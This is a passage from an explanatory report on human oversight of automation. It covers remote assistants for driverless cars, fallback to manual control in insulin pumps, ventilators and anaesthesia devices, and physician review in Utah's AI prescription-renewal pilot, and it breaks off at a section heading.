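Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledge that nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. Six of the seven companies say their staff never drive the cars remotely, so the 300-millisecond threshold matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure for its delay.

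Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo says it trains them on local US road rules, retrains them every six months and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. It also says distance matters less than the route data takes through the network, citing two of its US centres that are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay from abroad, but the difference is too small to affect most advice. A bigger worry is that a US court may find it hard to question an employee abroad after a crash.

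All the companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The investigators doubted this because of an incident in Texas.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports no crash. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo.

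Markey's staff asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information. The agent's location makes the first explanation less likely. The second is also doubtful. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove off, so a slightly old picture should have led to the same answer as a current one. The agent may have misread the picture, or the picture may have been poor. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

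In a similar case in San Francisco in January 2024, a remote agent gave a Waymo car an incorrect command at a red light, and the car entered the junction. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, describes the incident in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*.

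The companies' assurance is much stronger for collisions than for traffic rules. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, as the Waymo car did when it waited for the cyclist. But if it requests help because its software cannot reliably interpret a signal, it may have no better evidence for rejecting the answer.

A car could still give some weight to its own estimate. Suppose its software puts the chance that a bus is loading at 80%, and agents asked whether the bus is loading answer wrongly 2% of the time. Of 1,000 requests, 800 would involve a loading bus, and 16 of those would get a wrong "No". The other 200 would get 196 correct "No" answers. A car that followed every "No" would therefore drive past a loading bus in about 8% of those cases.

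If the car consulted a second agent whenever the first contradicted its estimate, and the two agents' errors were unrelated, the risk would fall to about 0.2%. In practice it would fall less, because both would see the same pictures. A second opinion also takes staff time, which is scarcest when many cars need help.

### When many cars need help at once

Seventy agents who spend 30 seconds on each request can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at the same moment, clearing them takes about seven minutes, and the average car waits nearly four. If each request takes a minute, the waits double. A minute is plausible in an emergency, since Koopman estimates in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene.

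On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

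The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, appears to confuse stops with cars when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but its count of at least 63 manual retrievals matches Waymo's figures.

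According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and fire crews were obstructed on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

The reason the queue became so long is unclear. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all those crossings took place between noon and the suspension, and each one needed an answer, remote staff would have received only about 20 requests a minute. Seventy agents should have been able to handle that, unless the requests came in a burst, took far longer than 30 seconds each or went to a much smaller group of qualified staff. At a city hearing in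 March, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. But the two are hard to separate, because Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for confirmation as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that rule led to more requests than its staff could handle.

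Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the staff's workload by removing some human checks, which seems reasonable for a manoeuvre the cars had already performed thousands of times. It would help less after an earthquake, when cars might encounter debris and improvised road closures that need individual answers.

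Koopman argues that companies need a way to bring in extra staff quickly for such events. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are and can call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of available taxis. Withdrawing cars limits new requests, but the cars already on the road still need somewhere to go.

More remote staff would not solve every problem. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so someone had to free them in the right order. Staff who each deal with one car at a time may not see which car has to move first.

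### Who is responsible for an answer

The companies say that remote staff only advise and that the automated system remains responsible for driving. This position draws on a 2023 guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, according to which remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. Aurora says that it led the effort to define the role. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the guide. The audit is evidence that Waymo's staff do not drive remotely, but it does not show whether the industry's definition assigns responsibility correctly.

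Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* proposes six human roles, each with its own safety duties. He argues that the choice between "driver" and "assistant" is too simple.

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls steering or speed | Remote driver |
| Supervisor | Watches and intervenes without a request | Safety driver |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | Agent who says whether a bus is loading |
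| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem | Agent who handles a crash |
| Standby | Stays ready to take on another role | Agent waiting in the pool |
| Maintainer | Checks, charges and repairs vehicles | Depot mechanic |

The dispute is mainly about whether remote agents who answer a car's questions are deciding what it does. Koopman argues that anyone whose answer changes what the car does has made a safety decision and owes reasonable care, and that the car would have no reason to ask if no answer could change what it does. The companies can reply that the software often resolves the question before the agent answers, and that the agent bears no responsibility for the result in those cases. But in Austin the car waited, received a "No" and drove on, which fits Koopman's description much better than the industry's.

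Koopman's preferred rule would make the manufacturer answerable for negligent driving whenever its system is engaged, even if the system acted on an agent's bad advice. He warns that blaming agents would turn them into what Elish calls moral crumple zones. In a case like Austin, it makes more sense to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it writes the question, selects the pictures, trains the agent and decides how much weight the car gives the answer. This reasoning would not excuse an agent who came to work drunk.

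The type of legal claim also affects what victims have to prove. In a product-liability claim, they generally have to show that the vehicle or its software was defective, which can require expensive technical evidence. A negligence claim against a driver depends on whether that person took reasonable care. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, reports the view that once a law names a remote driver as the vehicle's operator, courts can apply familiar rules for drivers and their employers. Those rules are harder to apply to remote assistants, because the companies deny that the assistants drive at all.

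Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, draws on the history of military drones. US Air Force pilots flew their drones with a joystick, while Army operators gave the same aircraft point-and-click commands after about ten weeks of training. Cummings (2010) argued that communication delays made manual flying much riskier, and reported that pilot error caused roughly half of all accidents involving the Air Force's Predator drones. That figure includes errors unrelated to delay, so it doesn't measure how much of the risk came from delay.

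Her account supports the companies' choice of assistance over remote driving, because an agent who suggests a path is closer to the Army operator than to the Air Force pilot. But she still warns, in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), that a delay or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths. After the San Francisco power cut, she said regulators needed to control how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

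In *Physics Today*'s Q&A (2026), Cummings also recalls military aircraft accidents in which pilots were unsure whether they or the computer had control. Remote assistance could create similar confusion if an agent answers casually because the car is supposed to reject mistakes, while the car relies on the agent's answer because its software has low confidence in its own decision.

### Rules on remote staff since spring 2026

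Koopman recommends that states require remote staff to hold a licence for the type of vehicle they help, complete defined training and work where the state's courts have jurisdiction over them. He also wants companies to record who took part in each exchange. California's April 2026 rules meet some of these recommendations by setting standards for remote drivers and assistants. According to Transport Topics, the rules also require companies to report more about immobilised vehicles.

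Since 1 July, California police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, as Inside Global Tech explains. If a remote agent's mistake caused a car to run a red light, the notice would go to the manufacturer, which is close to what Koopman wants.

Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance. In July, the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month, NHTSA said it was still creating performance requirements and industry guidance, the Associated Press reported. A rule on behaviour could cover remote staff indirectly. If it required cars to stop for school buses, a car that drove past one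 would break the rule even if a remote worker had given it the wrong answer.

NHTSA can also set conditions for individual companies. Zoox told Markey that a federal exemption for demonstrating its vehicles expressly allows remote guidance and imposes training and reporting requirements. Regulators could attach similar conditions to other exemptions, including a minimum number of remote staff for each vehicle or a maximum time for answering a request. These conditions would not apply to companies, such as Waymo, whose cars meet the federal standards and need no exemption.

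## Medical devices that dose or ventilate automatically, and their return to manual control

When automatic control fails, many medical devices continue at a fixed dose or setting and sound an alarm, because the patient still needs insulin or oxygen while someone works out why the device has stopped adjusting it. The person who responds takes over a treatment already under way, unlike a remote agent for a robotaxi, which can stand still while it waits for an answer.

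### The loop of sensor, algorithm and actuator

A closed-loop device combines a sensor, an algorithm that compares the sensor's readings with a target, and an actuator, such as a pump or gas valve, that delivers the treatment. Von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues (2020), in *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, point out that a ventilator without automation is also part of a loop, with the clinician as the controller. A nurse reads the monitor, compares the reading with the target and changes the settings. When the nurse leaves the bedside, nothing adjusts the settings if the patient gets worse. An automated ventilator can make those adjustments, so the clinician's job becomes choosing targets and watching the system.

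The most common type of controller in industry calculates its output u from the error e, the gap between the reading and the target:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ to suit the patient and the treatment.

Delays make automatic control difficult. Injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so a controller that used only the current glucose reading would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still taking effect, and glucose would fall too far. Von Platen and colleagues describe an experimental ventilator from 1978 that oscillated because its blood sensor responded slowly. Insulin pumps reduce the problem by estimating how much earlier insulin is still active and giving less.

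### What the FDA and the international standard ask for

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) sets out the agency's nonbinding expectations for manufacturers. It defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. If a sensor comes loose, for example, a drug pump can continue at a preset rate while alerting the user.

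The device should then display why it changed mode, how to fix the problem, and how much drug it delivered automatically. The fallback should not hinder the user from taking over. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, because the algorithm cannot otherwise account for it.

The guidance also recommends limiting what the algorithm can deliver, including a limit on the total dose that counts any drug the body has not yet responded to. The device should warn the user as it approaches a limit, for example when it has been delivering at the maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

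A control loop that works well can also hide a problem. If a patient is bleeding, a device may hold blood pressure steady by repeatedly raising the dose of a blood-pressure drug, so the pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore wants such devices to display past and current doses, with alarms where necessary.

If a manufacturer relies on a person to prevent harm, it should test whether people can do so. The tests should look for automation bias and complacency, and the FDA suggests that trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions. Ben Green wants governments to provide similar evidence before they rely on human oversight. The FDA's guidance sets no response time like the ten seconds in the UN rules for Level 3 cars. A single figure would make little sense, since an anaesthetist may have a minute to act and someone wearing an insulin pump may have an hour.

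The guidance repeatedly refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) applies the standard to many kinds of controller, including adaptive ones and neural networks, and warns that the usual ways of validating software may not be enough for them. According to Johner Institute's *Closed loop systems*, manufacturers must provide alarms where a fallback is necessary, log the system's variables, and limit outputs where needed. They must also analyse how disturbances could affect the loop and test it under worst-case conditions.

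### How an insulin pump leaves automatic mode

The automated insulin pumps in wide use are hybrid systems. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that the algorithm adjusts the background (basal) insulin and may add correction doses, but the wearer still enters a dose for each meal. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, released in 2016, was the first on the market. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, it adjusted background insulin every five minutes, and the wearer had to calibrate its sensor with a fingerstick reading every 12 hours.

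Manufacturers limit automatic insulin doses in several ways. The pump has a maximum rate, accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses, and stops delivery when it predicts low glucose. Tandem's Control-IQ system can also give an automatic correction up to once an hour. Each correction is 60% of the calculated dose, up to 6 units.

If a pump has delivered insulin at its maximum rate for hours and glucose is still high, the tube may be blocked or the sensor may be wrong, and more automatic insulin will not help. A time limit protects against this. The 670G left automatic mode after four hours at its maximum rate or two and a half hours at its minimum. It also left if glucose stayed very high, the wearer missed a calibration, or sensor readings stopped for too long.

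Newer systems tolerate more before they give up. The table shows what four systems do when sensor readings stop.

| System | While readings are missing | If they stay missing |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Fixed rate based on recent use, for up to 90 minutes | Manual mode, at the wearer's programmed rate |
| MiniMed 780G | Fixed rate based on recent use, for up to 4 hours | Manual mode, at the wearer's programmed rate |
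| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, the lower of the programmed rate and the rate it has learned | Stays at that rate and alerts the wearer |
| Tandem Control-IQ | After 20 minutes, the programmed rate | Stays at the programmed rate |

In manual mode, the wearer has to check glucose, decide on corrections, and find and fix the fault, which may mean replacing the sensor, moving a phone closer or changing the tube that carries the insulin. The programmed insulin rate also has to be right, but someone who has used automatic mode for two years may never have updated it, and a child may have grown a lot in that time.

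In manual mode, Medtronic's pump can still suspend insulin before a predicted glucose low, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. This feature needs a working sensor, so it helps if the pump left automatic mode because of a dosing limit but not if the sensor has failed.

### A handover with three units still active

Suppose a pump leaves automatic mode when its wearer's glucose is 150 mg/dL (8.3 mmol/L). The wearer has 3 units of insulin still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. Without any new dose, the active insulin could lower glucose by

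3 × 40 = 120 mg/dL

This would leave it at 30 mg/dL (1.7 mmol/L), low enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness.

But the reading of 150 looks slightly high. If the target is 110, a wearer who is not shown the active insulin might calculate a correction of (150 − 110)/40 = 1 unit. Together with the 3 units still active, that dose could lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, which is more than the entire reading. Subtracting the active insulin gives 1 − 3 = −2 units, so the wearer should take no insulin and eat something. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, about 20 grams would bring glucose back to the target.

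This simplified calculation assumes that the wearer is not digesting food, that each unit always has the same effect, that the background rate exactly matches the body's needs, and that the liver does not release extra sugar as glucose falls. If the 3 units were for a 30-gram meal the wearer has just eaten, glucose might end up near 150 again, and another 20 grams would push it too high. The wearer therefore needs to know about recent meals as well as active insulin.

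The example also shows that falling back to a fixed rate carries a risk. In automatic mode, the pump would probably have predicted the fall and stopped delivery. At a programmed rate of 1 unit an hour, stopping for two hours would have withheld 2 units, enough to offset 80 mg/dL of the fall, although part of that benefit would have come later. A pump that has lost its sensor keeps delivering those units. Omnipod 5 reduces this risk by using the lower of two rates, which leaves glucose somewhat higher.

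If the active insulin acted evenly over three hours, glucose would drop below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for a low, after about two hours. That gives a wearer who is awake plenty of time to respond, but a sleeping wearer depends on an alarm. If the sensor has failed, the pump can report the lost signal but cannot detect the low.

### Time in automatic mode, and why people gave up the 670G

Automatic dosing improves glucose control. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Over six months, the share of time in the target range of 70–180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The gain is more than two and a half hours a day. After a pump failure, one person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused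 by a lack of insulin.

The 670G's main trial reported a smaller gain, from 66.7% to 72.2%, and had no control group. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, cites studies in which 33% of adults had stopped using the 670G after 12 months and 30% of children had stopped after six months. Their main reasons were sensor error alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibrations and fingerstick checks.

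Others kept the pump but used its automation less. *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started hybrid closed-loop therapy. They spent 78% of the time in automatic mode after four weeks and 63% after six months. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* cites a diverse group of adults in which 31% never turned the automatic feature on. People gave up because of technical problems, cost, supply difficulties, discomfort and disappointment with the results.

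Each of the 670G's exits from automated mode and requests for a fingerstick had a safety reason, but together they led some people to go back to manual dosing full-time, which gave them none of the protection of automation. A manufacturer that judges an exit rule only by the bad doses it prevents will therefore overestimate the rule's value.

Later systems interrupt people less. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (2022) reports that 4,120 users of the 670G's successor spent an average of 94.1% of the time in automatic mode. They left automatic mode 0.9 times a week, 0.5 times by choice and 0.4 times because the pump exited it. At that rate, the pump forced a return to manual control about 21 times a year. If those exits were spread evenly over the day, about seven of them would happen while a user who sleeps eight hours a night was asleep.

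| System and users | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| Hybrid systems, Australian children | 78% at four weeks, 63% at six months |
| Loop, 481 users over six months | At least 83% (median) |
| Control-IQ, randomised trial | 90% (median) |
| MiniMed 780G, 4,120 users | 94.1% (mean) |

These figures come from different groups, so they are not a reliable way to rank the systems. The 780G figures also exclude people who never started automatic mode. The 780G's users had a working sensor only 92.2% of the time, less than their time in automatic mode, probably because the pump stays in that mode for a while at a fixed rate after readings stop. If so, the pump was not adjusting doses to sensor readings during some of the hours counted as automatic.

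Loop began as free software that people with diabetes wrote for themselves. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, connection and communication problems made up 27% of the problems users reported. A commercial version of Loop now runs on the twiist pump, which went on sale in the United States in 2025. The 780G, Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ were also on sale that year, and none needs routine fingerstick calibration with its current sensors. They still depend on the wearer to announce meals and keep several devices connected.

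### Recalls over stopped pumps and silent alarms

Those connections can also cause failures. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. The restarts caused constant Bluetooth communication, which drained the pump's battery, and some pumps shut down earlier than their wearers expected. The dosing algorithm worked as designed, but a pump that had shut down could not deliver insulin in any mode. By mid-April of that year, Tandem had received 224 reports of injury and none of death.

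In August 2025 Tandem warned that a wiring fault in the speaker that sounds warnings on some t:slim X2 pumps could trigger an error that stops insulin delivery. The pump also loses contact with the sensor that monitors the wearer's glucose. Tandem reported 700 adverse events and 59 injuries.

Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors for several automated pumps, recalled some of its handheld receivers in 2025 because their speakers might not sound an alert. In February 2025, the FDA also warned that users of smartphone diabetes apps had missed alerts after connecting headphones, changing notification settings or updating the phone's operating system. The agency had received reports of severe low blood sugar, ketoacidosis and deaths in which missed alerts may have played a part. Because a manufacturer cannot control every phone setting, a pump should not rely on a phone as its only alarm.

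### Automatic ventilation

Intensive-care patients have trained staff nearby, which should make a handover safer. Sinnige and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial of automatic ventilation, ACTiVE, in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*. Seven intensive-care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomly assigned adults to conventional ventilation under a strict protocol or to INTELLiVENT-ASV, which measures oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide and continuously adjusts the ventilator's settings. The researchers analysed 1,201 of the 1,514 patients. Most of the others were excluded because the hospitals had not obtained written consent after enrolment.

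Patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28 days with automation, and 16.3 days without it. The death rate was 37.2% with automation and 36.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Severe oxygen shortage was less common with automation (16.0% against 21.1%), as were rescue treatments such as turning the patient face down (14.4% against 20.3%), but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

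The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review by intensive-care doctors, concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automatic ventilation. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the results are compatible with a death rate anywhere from 14% lower to 25% higher. The trial shows that automation performed about as well as attentive staff following a good protocol. Automation might do better in hospitals with fewer staff, but the trial didn't include any.

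Clinicians could override the system's presets at any time. They seldom switched out of the automatic mode, which ran for a median of 96% of patient hours. That figure does not measure how often they changed a target while leaving the automation running. A much smaller trial, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, did count manual changes. Among 24 patients with severe lung injury, clinicians made a median of 2 adjustments in 48 hours with automation and 17 without it.

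Making fewer adjustments saves staff work, but it also gives them fewer occasions to look closely at the patient and may erode their skills, as Bainbridge warned. A trial that follows each patient for a few weeks cannot measure a loss of skill that takes years. Automation does not necessarily reduce alarms, either. Among 220 heart-surgery patients in *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs conventional ventilation*, the rate of critical alarms was similar with both types of ventilation.

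### Automatic oxygen and a bad sensor signal

Douin, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested automatic oxygen treatment in a trial of 300 patients at four US hospitals who were breathing extra oxygen through a mask or nasal tube. The device kept blood oxygen in the target range 85% of the time, compared with 63% when nurses and therapists adjusted the flow. Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. The trial found no clear benefit in deaths, respiratory failure or time in hospital.

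Every patient wore two oxygen sensors, only one of which controlled the device. Critical Care Reviews notes that the advantage of automation was 28 percentage points on the controlling sensor but only 14 on the other. A controller acts on its own sensor's readings, including the errors, so judging it by that sensor makes the results look better than they are. Manufacturers of other closed-loop devices could also use an independent sensor in their trials.

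In one sleeping patient, a poor signal led the device to raise the oxygen flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. The researchers afterwards required humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute. The harm was minor, but the controller responded to a bad reading by giving more and more, which is the failure that a pump's time limits guard against.

The device's alarm sounded only in the patient's room, so staff at the central monitoring station relied on the second sensor. The published results omit how often clinicians overrode the device. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log the number of clinician interventions, and trial reports should include that number because it shows how much of the result is due to the device.

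### Closed-loop anaesthesia and the end of Sedasys

In closed-loop anaesthesia, the sensor usually records the brain's electrical activity and converts it into a score for depth of unconsciousness. Liu, Chazot and colleagues (2011) compared automatic and manual control of two drugs, the anaesthetic propofol and the painkiller remifentanil, in 167 patients. The score stayed in the target range 82% of the time with automatic control and 71% with manual control. As with oxygen, this result measures only how well each method controlled a reading, and the trial was too small to compare rare harms such as waking during surgery.

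Electrical surgical tools and muscle-relaxing drugs can disturb the sensor's signal, so the score may change when the patient's consciousness has not. The patient may wake if the device then stops the anaesthetic, or blood pressure may fall if it gives more. Giving the anaesthetic at a fixed rate can cover a short loss of signal, and an anaesthetist is already in the room to take over.

Sedasys, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, was intended to replace the anaesthetist in routine examinations of the bowel and stomach. It delivered propofol for light to moderate sedation while monitoring breathing and oxygen. It also prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset, and treated a missing response as a sign of too much drug. The device could reduce or stop the dose automatically, but only a clinician could increase it. An error in the automation was therefore more likely to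 leave the patient too awake than too deeply sedated.

In a trial of 1,000 patients, Pambianco and colleagues (2011) found that oxygen levels fell less with Sedasys than with the standard sedatives. The FDA had rejected the device in 2010 but approved it in 2013 for healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available. This meant someone could take over from the machine, but it also reduced the savings that were the main reason to buy it. Anaesthetists' organisations had opposed the device, and many doctors preferred deeper sedation than it allowed. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales.

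The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the safety of automatic sedation. Manufacturers have since had more success with devices that assist an anaesthetist. In 2022 the FDA approved a GE HealthCare system that holds the concentration of anaesthetic gas in a patient's breath at a level the anaesthetist chooses.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (2026) reviews devices that control blood pressure. Some only advise, others wait for a clinician to confirm each change, and the most automated act alone unless someone overrides them. Requiring confirmation guards against a bad automatic dose, but when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the delay can be the greater danger.

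### Taking over from a pump and from a car

A driverless car's fallback is usually to park, which ends the need for a driver, but an insulin pump's fallback to a preset rate only postpones the handover to manual control. That rate may be adequate for a few hours, but it becomes less suitable with every meal, illness or bout of exercise. Switching the pump off is worse because pump users normally take no long-acting insulin and can develop ketoacidosis within hours of losing their supply.

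Device makers also find it harder than carmakers to choose who takes over. A carmaker can require a licensed, alert adult in the driver's seat, but Omnipod 5 is available for children from the age of two, whose parents may be asleep in another room or at work while the child is at nursery. An adult wearer may be ill, and low glucose itself causes confusion, so the failure that requires a takeover can leave the wearer unable to manage it.

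A pump's designers should expect some night-time alarms to go unanswered, and choose a fallback dose that is tolerable until morning. That favours giving slightly too little insulin, because one night of moderately high glucose is usually much less dangerous than a severe low. The pump should also hold requests that can wait, such as routine sensor changes, until daytime, so that a night-time alarm nearly always means someone has to get up.

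## Clinicians as the check on diagnostic and prescribing AI

Experiments show that clinicians who review an AI system's diagnoses or prescriptions miss many of its errors and sometimes reject a correct answer in favour of a wrong one. This happens even though they are trained and usually have minutes or hours to decide, whereas a person woken by an insulin pump's alarm may have to act while half asleep.

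### Three ways to divide the work

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and the clinician decides. During a colonoscopy, for example, software can mark possible adenomas (benign growths that may turn into cancer) on the video, and the doctor decides whether to remove them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed two randomised trials of such software. In one trial, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, they found them in 29.1% with it and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

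In the second arrangement, the AI handles routine cases and clinicians review a sample or the doubtful ones. Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial used a cautious version. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in the trial's AI group, software scored the mammograms for risk and sent only the riskiest to two radiologists. One radiologist still read each of the others. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is meant to go further, with no doctor reviewing most renewals.

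The third arrangement lets the AI act alone on a narrow task. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends retesting in a year. In the main trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

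Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The software would refer 87 of them, along with about 84 people who do not have it. A specialist would then see 171 people instead of 1,000 and could correct the false referrals. But nobody would review the 13 missed cases, so those patients would remain undiagnosed at least until their next test or until they developed symptoms.

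### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, a US health-technology company, began offering AI prescription renewals in Utah in January 2026. The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive state rules for companies testing AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, covers 192 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI may not prescribe controlled drugs, start a new treatment or change an existing one.

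A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician. The patient can request a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

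Physicians review less as the trial goes on.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the trial was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch, so a physician was approving every renewal. The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension allowed, which could last up to a year.

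In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because only disputed renewals received a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom it had failed to ask about. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent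 evaluation had begun.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to misuse the system. A trial of this size cannot rule out rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients were seriously harmed, the state could be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm was below about 1.2%.

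Phase 3 would catch few individual errors. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5–10% sample would include at most one of the ten on average, and the patient might already have taken the medicine. Sampling can show that a system makes many errors, but protecting a particular patient depends on the AI or the pharmacist recognising the problem before the patient takes the medicine.

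Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did, the physicians' reviews would apply to an older version. Michelle Mello of Stanford University has warned that companies may change an AI tool significantly after its adoption without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

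In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial, saying they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. It is unclear whether the system needs FDA authorisation. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought it (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

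Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue, but the state will not discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. This protection is fair to a physician who never saw the case, and it prevents the misplaced blame that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But the protection also makes the company's liability more important, and Mello found the contract unclear on that point. The state has since reported changes to the service's terms to clarify liability.

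### Whether clinicians notice wrong suggestions

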